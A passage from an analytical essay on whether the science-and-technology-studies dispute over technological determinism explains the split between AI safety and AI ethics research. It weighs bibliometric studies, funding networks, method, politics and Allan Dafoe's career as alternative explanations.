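Their other headline figure needs more caution. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and they repeat this in the version published in July 2026. But their table of results covers the 5% of authors with the most co-authors, not 5% of papers. These people appear in 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the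 figure was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people hold almost any network of co-authors together, so very little of this concentration comes from the divide between the fields.

Another of their tests shows the divide better. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random.

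Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including papers that had not gone through peer review. A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores produced four groups:

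- Radical confrontation, in which a paper tries to discredit the other field (32 papers)
- Disengagement, in which it doesn't engage with the other field's positions (95.4% of papers)
- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which it places the two fields' concerns side by side without working through their disagreements (72 papers)
- Critical bridging, in which it faces the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together (59 papers)

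Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, but that was over four times the rate among safety papers. Safety papers were more likely to fall into the last two groups. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether a refusal occurred. A paper on bias in mortgage lending that never mentions human extinction may simply be about mortgages. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure doesn't compare two independent judgements.

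None of these numbers measures the influence of STS. Two fields could ignore each other whether both or neither drew on Winner and Suchman, and researchers can learn from a book without writing a paper with its author. Most of the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied are about machine learning or language processing, whereas STS scholars publish mainly in books and in journals such as *Social Studies of Science*. The period they studied also begins a year after Selbst and colleagues' paper.

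The best available evidence of STS influence is indirect and comes from the papers' topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the ethics papers discussed institutional transparency or methods for involving the people a system affects. Both topics are consistent with STS influence, but designers also inherited participatory methods from Scandinavian projects with trade unions in the 1970s. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how each field's mix of disciplines affects its problems and standards of evidence.

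A direct test would be to count the papers in both collections that cite STS journals or leading STS books. Someone would still have to read a sample, because the count would miss researchers who took SCOT second-hand by citing only Selbst and colleagues, and would include any who mention Winner's bridges in the first paragraph but never use the argument.

### STS and its neighbours inside AI safety

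Some safety researchers do study the social setting of AI systems. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" way to evaluate the safety of generative AI in three layers. For a medical chatbot, the first layer would examine whether its answers are correct, the second whether patients understand and act on them, and the third how health services change when millions of people consult it. The second and third layers resemble what Selbst and colleagues wanted from research on fairness.

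The large studies probably miss some of this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded the emerging approach called "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice. They also suspect that some safety papers have responded to calls for a sociotechnical approach without integrating much from AI ethics.

Other researchers have borrowed from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its managers and regulators, rather than of one broken part. Roel Dobbe applied it to AI in 2022, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), cites work on system safety alongside studies of aircraft and medicines. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort pushes organisations towards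 the limit of safe operation. This pressure resembles the race between AI developers, but it can exist without competition. Like STS, system safety studies institutions, but it grew mainly out of engineering and psychology, so counting it as STS would exaggerate STS's influence.

Accident theory has a better claim to be an influence from science and technology studies, since it comes from sociology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in 2018. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, draws on accident research and treats the failings of AI companies as a distinct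 source of catastrophe.

Perrow's theory is unusual among ideas borrowed from the social sciences because it includes a fairly strong claim that technology shapes outcomes. He thought that the structure of some technologies makes accidents inevitable, however well people run them. But he didn't think people had to build these technologies, and he recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

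Sociologists have also begun to study AI safety from outside the field. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines how researchers design experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. STS scholars can learn about AI safety from such work, but safety researchers won't necessarily use it.

One STS debate, over determinism, did reach AI safety directly. Dafoe published his 2015 article on the subject in *Science, Technology & Human Values*, a leading STS journal, and later founded a research centre on AI governance and joined Google DeepMind.

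## Does the dispute over determinism explain the split?

The dispute probably explains only a small part of the split. Critics of AI safety do object to determinism, but they nearly always raise other objections too, and most wrote after the two fields had formed. People's views on determinism are also a poor predictor of what they work on. Dafoe defended it and went into AI safety, the founders of Mechanize defend it and want to automate the economy, and some of the people most afraid of superintelligence reject it.

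### What would have to be true

The hypothesis is that STS scholars stayed out of AI safety because its reasoning looked determinist to them. It implies that more of them would have joined if safety researchers had described the same dangers as the result of decisions that people could refuse to make.

If the dispute over determinism explains the split, STS scholars should have given their rejection of determinism as a reason for not working on AI safety, or at least acted as if it were one. They should also have held this view early enough to affect what they worked on, probably before 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave AI safety a technical agenda. Finally, people who reject determinism should be less likely to work on AI safety than otherwise similar people who don't.

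Scholars who cite determinism as a reason for the split are easy to find. Bhaskar Mitra's *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* lists the rejection of determinism among five features that set critical research on search technology apart from the mainstream. The others are a structural analysis of oppression, solidarity with the oppressed, the view that society constructs knowledge, and political action as part of research. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others who had written with them on the dangers of large language models answered the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to a seemingly predetermined technological future. But most of their statement was about exploited workers, the taking of people's data, the concentration of power, and how hypothetical dangers distract from the harm AI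 systems already do to people.

None of these critics comes from STS. Mitra and Gebru are computer scientists, and Bender is a linguist. Their statements show that the objection to determinism spread into computing, but they don't show that it kept STS scholars out of AI safety.

The timing is a bigger problem. Most STS scholars had probably never heard of AI safety before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so they could not have rejected it earlier. A similar objection did exist by then. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised the ethics of nanotechnology for reasoning from "if" to "then". Writers would start with a technology that might one day exist, say what people must do about it, and in doing so treat a possible future as certain. An STS scholar who had read Nordmann could easily have applied this criticism to superintelligence. But Nordmann was writing about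 nanotechnology and human enhancement, and he was as worried about wasted attention as about inevitability.

Other explanations make different predictions about who stays away.

| Explanation | Who stays out of AI safety | Who would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | People who think technology could have taken another course | A safety researcher who stresses how often societies have refused a technology |
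| Moral priority | People who put today's victims first | A safety researcher with no interest in the far future |
| Money and contacts | People whom the field's funders and recruiters never reached | STS scholars who turned down good offers |
| Method | People who work from interviews, archives and cases | An ethnographer who takes a job on a safety team |
| "AI" is not one thing | People who doubt that advanced AI is a real category | Someone who dislikes the category but works on catastrophic risk |
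| Politics | People who distrust the companies and movements behind the field | A fierce critic of AI companies who works on safety |

More than one of these can be true, since a scholar can have several reasons at once.

### Values and recruitment

Many people went into AI safety because they accept longtermism, and many critics stay away because they think it neglects people whom AI is harming now. Both sides say so openly, so this explanation has better documentation than the others. It is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody needs longtermism to fear an AI catastrophe. If Carlsmith's 5% were the chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be

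0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million.

Carlsmith's estimate covers more than extinction, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that someone who cared only about people alive today could still decide to work on AI safety if they believed the number. Many critics don't believe it, for reasons that have little to do with morality. Part of the apparent disagreement about values is therefore a disagreement about facts.

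Contacts mattered too, as Dafoe's career shows. By 2018 he had written papers with Bostrom and with Grace. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that grew out of effective altruism, lists both papers next to an essay on AI policy careers in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He was then urging people to enter the field because it was about to grow enormously. When he returned to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he could name several people who had become prominent after passing through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which he founded. One of them, Jade Leung, had gone to OpenAI and then become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

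AI ethics had its own funders. In 2017 a group of foundations and technology investors put $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A young sociologist of technology was probably more likely to know somebody paid by that fund than somebody at GovAI. These separate funders and contacts would have kept the fields apart even if nobody in either had an opinion about determinism. It is hard to say how much they mattered, because people also befriend and fund those who already agree with them.

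### Method

Dafoe blames the quarrel between constructivists and determinists mainly on method. He told 80,000 Hours that constructivists used ethnography and sociology, which are good at recording who decided what, and answered the questions those methods could answer. A study of a single firm over a few years will rarely include a war. People who fear losing a war also absorb that fear into their ordinary thinking, so one observer sees competition where another sees an ideology of national greatness.

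Dafoe compares the situation to an imaginary science of waves. Some scientists explain waves by the wind and others by stones thrown into the water. Then a colleague reports that, wherever she travels, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. Dafoe thinks the others would be wrong to dismiss her just because she can't say how the Moon would pull on water, though he accepts that the missing mechanism is a weakness. With his own theory of military and economic competition, he tried to supply such a mechanism for history.

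Differences in method could also explain the split between STS and AI safety, even if neither side held a view about what drives history. A safety researcher who wants to know what models will be able to do in 2030 gets little help from an ethnographer's year of observation in one office, which doesn't produce a probability.

If method is the real cause, determinism would still appear to predict who joins AI safety. Suppose that there are 100 scholars trained in case studies and 100 trained in modelling. Twenty of the first group and 70 of the second are determinists. Five per cent of the case-study scholars go into AI safety, and 40% of the modellers do, whatever they think about determinism. Then

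share of determinists who join = (1 + 28) / 90 ≈ 32%,

share of everyone else who join = (4 + 12) / 110 ≈ 15%.

In this invented example, determinists are more than twice as likely to join, although determinism has no effect on anybody's decision. Real comparisons face the same problem because, as Misa noticed, scholars who use close-up methods tend to reach constructivist conclusions. Isolating the effect of determinism would require comparing people with the same training, which nobody seems to have done. The bibliometric studies of the two fields didn't measure authors' beliefs.

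### Is there such a thing as AI?

Another reason to stay away from AI safety is the belief that it has no proper subject. In *The Uncontroversial "Thingness" of AI* (2023), Lucy Suchman, whose study of photocopier users influenced early work on AI and society, asked how people came to treat AI as a single thing when they disagree about everything else about it. She argued that even warnings about its dangers make "AI" seem more real and more able to act, which helps attract investment. She wanted critics to study particular techniques instead, including where people use them and with what effects. A scholar who agreed with her would have to accept a category they distrust before starting work on AI safety.

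Bender (2026) gives the fullest version of this view in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, where she declines to define the term. She says it was a marketing term from the start, because John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a grant proposal to tie together the unrelated problems they wanted to work on. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, or match photos of faces. Bender argues that selling these as one technology creates the illusion of something that can learn anything.

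She thinks language models strengthen the illusion. To understand a sentence, people ask what its writer meant, so they have to imagine a mind behind it, and they can't easily stop when a machine produced the words. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

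Someone who accepts this account does not need to call AI safety determinist. If chatbots only manipulate the form of language, then anyone who worries about their plans misunderstands what they are, regardless of who builds them or why. Bender also criticises the assumption that AI is an inevitable future towards which everybody must race. She calls it a colonialist viewpoint, in which technology companies take the place of the imperial powers that once claimed to represent progress. But this criticism takes up very little of a long article that is mostly about labour, accountability, power and unsupported claims.

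Her objection works better against advertising than against risk scholarship. Carlsmith defined the systems he was worried about by what they could do, so his argument doesn't depend on whether a chess program also counts as "AI". Her claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems also fits current technology less well than it fitted older programs, because a single language model can now translate, write code and work on mathematical problems. Still, scholars can stay away from a field for a reason that turns out to be wrong, and her objection is at least as plausible an explanation of the split as determinism.

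### Politics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the political case against the field in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Bender, they read the movements' main texts closely and traced connections among them, including shared communities and roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements rank people by intelligence and weigh present suffering against an enormous number of simulated people who might live in the far future, and that the goal of building artificial general intelligence comes from this tradition.

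Torres's change of position is good evidence for the political and moral explanations. Torres once wrote about existential risk as a supporter of the field, and the later criticism is mainly about what longtermists value and whose interests those values serve.

James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already replied in 2023, when the acronym was in circulation but the paper wasn't yet out. They argued that the acronym resembles a conspiracy theory because it ties together people with very different politics. The objection has some force. A common ancestry can't explain why some of these people want to ban superintelligence and others want it as soon as possible. Nor does a repugnant ancestry show that a warning is false. But even if Gebru and Torres are wrong about the history, their view can affect careers, because a scholar who thinks a field descends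 from eugenics won't apply for a job in it.

The dispute over determinism is also hard to separate from politics. Dotson, citing Winner, Bijker and others, wrote in 2015 that STS scholars already recognised the "antidemocratic slant" of determinism. So an STS scholar who calls AI safety determinist may be making a political objection in the vocabulary of her field.

### People who cross the line

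Dafoe's career is the best test case, because he has been on both sides. As a student he wanted to know what shapes history and how people could steer it, and he was curious about long-run patterns such as the return of Germany and Japan to their earlier growth paths after 1945. He began a doctorate at Cornell, in the department where Trevor Pinch, co-author of the bicycle study, taught. He told 80,000 Hours that people there told him his questions were technological determinism, which they called a straw man that nobody serious defended.

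Dafoe became a political scientist. Before 2016, he was a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and taught statistical methods, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe*. In his article defending determinism, he thanks Bijker, Pinch's co-author. He then founded GovAI at Oxford, and he now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's page *Allan Dafoe*.

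This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears. An STS department did discourage the kind of question that AI safety later asked, but Cornell's objection was to a way of studying history, and Dafoe's account of it doesn't mention AI. His case also shows a determinist leaving STS, whereas the hypothesis is about constructivists who never joined AI safety. STS did not exclude him permanently either, since one of its leading journals published his defence of determinism, and Dotson cited it in another the same year.

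Dafoe still believes in something like the autonomy claim. He argues that neural networks couldn't have succeeded much earlier, because computing was too expensive, or much later, because cheap computing would have let any doctoral student find the same methods. Yet he explained his move to DeepMind as a constructivist could have, saying that in pivotal periods a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and that he could do more good by advising them from inside the company. His theory allows for both views, since in it people have more influence over short periods than over long ones, but predicting his career from the word "determinist" would have given the wrong answer about this move.

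He also thinks AI safety rests on the idea of differential development. People could have invented the seat belt before the car, he says, and had it ready when cars arrived. Safety research likewise assumes that slightly more effort than the market would pay for can make a difference. He doubts this often works, partly because someone has to find two viable paths, one of which others are neglecting, but a strict determinist would have no reason to try.

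Belief in inevitability doesn't make people safety researchers, since accelerationists hold it too. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil all worked at Epoch AI, whose figures safety researchers often use, before they founded Mechanize. They use the forecasters' methods but don't share their fears. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start the effective accelerationism movement, argues that thermodynamics favours larger and more intelligent civilisations. Accelerationists differ from safety researchers mainly in how dangerous they think the technology is.

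Some catastrophic risk researchers side against determinism. Maas and Grace collect cases of restraint, Cremer and Kemp criticise determinism in their own field, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that STS scholars were reacting to how AI safety looked from outside, and that in 2014 an outsider would have seen Bostrom and Kurzweil. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis a claim about first impressions, which nobody seems to have recorded.

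### Determinism on every side

If determinism kept STS scholars out of AI safety, it should also have kept them out of other fields where they found it, and the record doesn't fit this well. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024), who co-wrote the paper on the five traps, finds determinism among both promoters and critics of AI. She defines it as the belief that if people do x, then y is inevitable, so "social media will destroy democracy" is as determinist as the promise that it will connect the world. Investors reward confident promises, and the people who fund critics or publish opinion pieces reward confident warnings. She adds that critics use the word "determinist" to dismiss inventors and companies as ignorant of history and society, while people who hear an equally determinist warning dismiss the critic as an enemy of progress.

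Her definition covers only the shaping claim. Someone who says that social media will destroy democracy may well think that nobody had to build it. The usual charge against AI risk scholarship, however, is that it makes the autonomy claim by treating the building of AI as inevitable.

As a remedy, boyd recommends thinking in probabilities. A new bridge or a course of chemotherapy makes some futures more likely and others less, without settling which one will happen. Good doctors then check what happened and adjust the treatment, and she asks why people who predict that AI will disrupt an industry so seldom set up ways to find out whether it has. Carlsmith tries to think in a similar way when he assigns his six credences. So at least one scholar close to STS objects to false certainty, and AI risk scholars partly answer her objection when they give their beliefs as percentages.

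Mitra's article poses a different problem for the hypothesis. He accuses mainstream fairness research of determinism, but he worked on fair ranking for several years, says he is grateful to the people who started it, and wants to change it. The same objection can therefore lead a scholar to reform a field or to avoid it. Something else has to explain the difference, perhaps whether the scholar already has colleagues in the field or agrees that its problems are real.

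Mitra criticizes alignment researchers for training models on human feedback without asking who has the power to choose the values. He doesn't mention determinism when he discusses alignment.

### Whose terms?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who studies science and technology, made a similar complaint in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They noted reports that AI companies were investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that AI safety's technical agenda couldn't answer the most important questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

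Lazar and Nelson took the dangers seriously and disputed who should define them, without telling anyone to stay out. If they are right, the split is partly due to differing definitions of safety. Someone who studies how nurses react to a faulty diagnostic program is working on safety in their sense, but a study that sorts papers by keyword might well classify her work as AI ethics.

Institutions can change the field's boundary without consulting researchers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A sociologist of technology could end up outside the field as a result, without changing her views or her work. An editorial can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that "stayed out" is sometimes the wrong description.

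### Cause, marker or justification

The dispute over determinism seems to be mostly a marker of other differences between the two fields. In STS, a dislike of determinism tends to come with training in case studies, a wish for democratic control of technology, and distance from effective altruism and its money. Any one of these could have kept a scholar out of AI safety. Even if Bostrom had never written the completion conjecture, an ethnographer who distrusts technology billionaires and numerical forecasts would still have had little reason to join.

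Some critics probably also use the charge to justify a position they already held. By 2023 the two fields were competing for the attention of governments, and "determinist" was a convenient label for a rival. Critics have applied it even to people who are asking for a halt. But this can't be true of everyone who makes the charge. Mitra evidently means it, because he uses it against his own colleagues and, after nearly two decades as a researcher in large technology companies, left in protest at the harm they do.

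The strongest case that the dispute over determinism caused the split is indirect, and it fits the dates better than the original hypothesis. Dafoe regrets that historians of technology have done so little work on large-scale questions since constructivism took over. If other students who wanted to study long-run trends got the answer he got at Cornell, many of them presumably also left. STS would then have had few people interested in forecasting by the time AI safety began to recruit, even if no constructivist had read anything about superintelligence. One career is thin evidence for this, but researchers could check it by asking people who left STS departments in the 1990s and 2000s what they had wanted to study.
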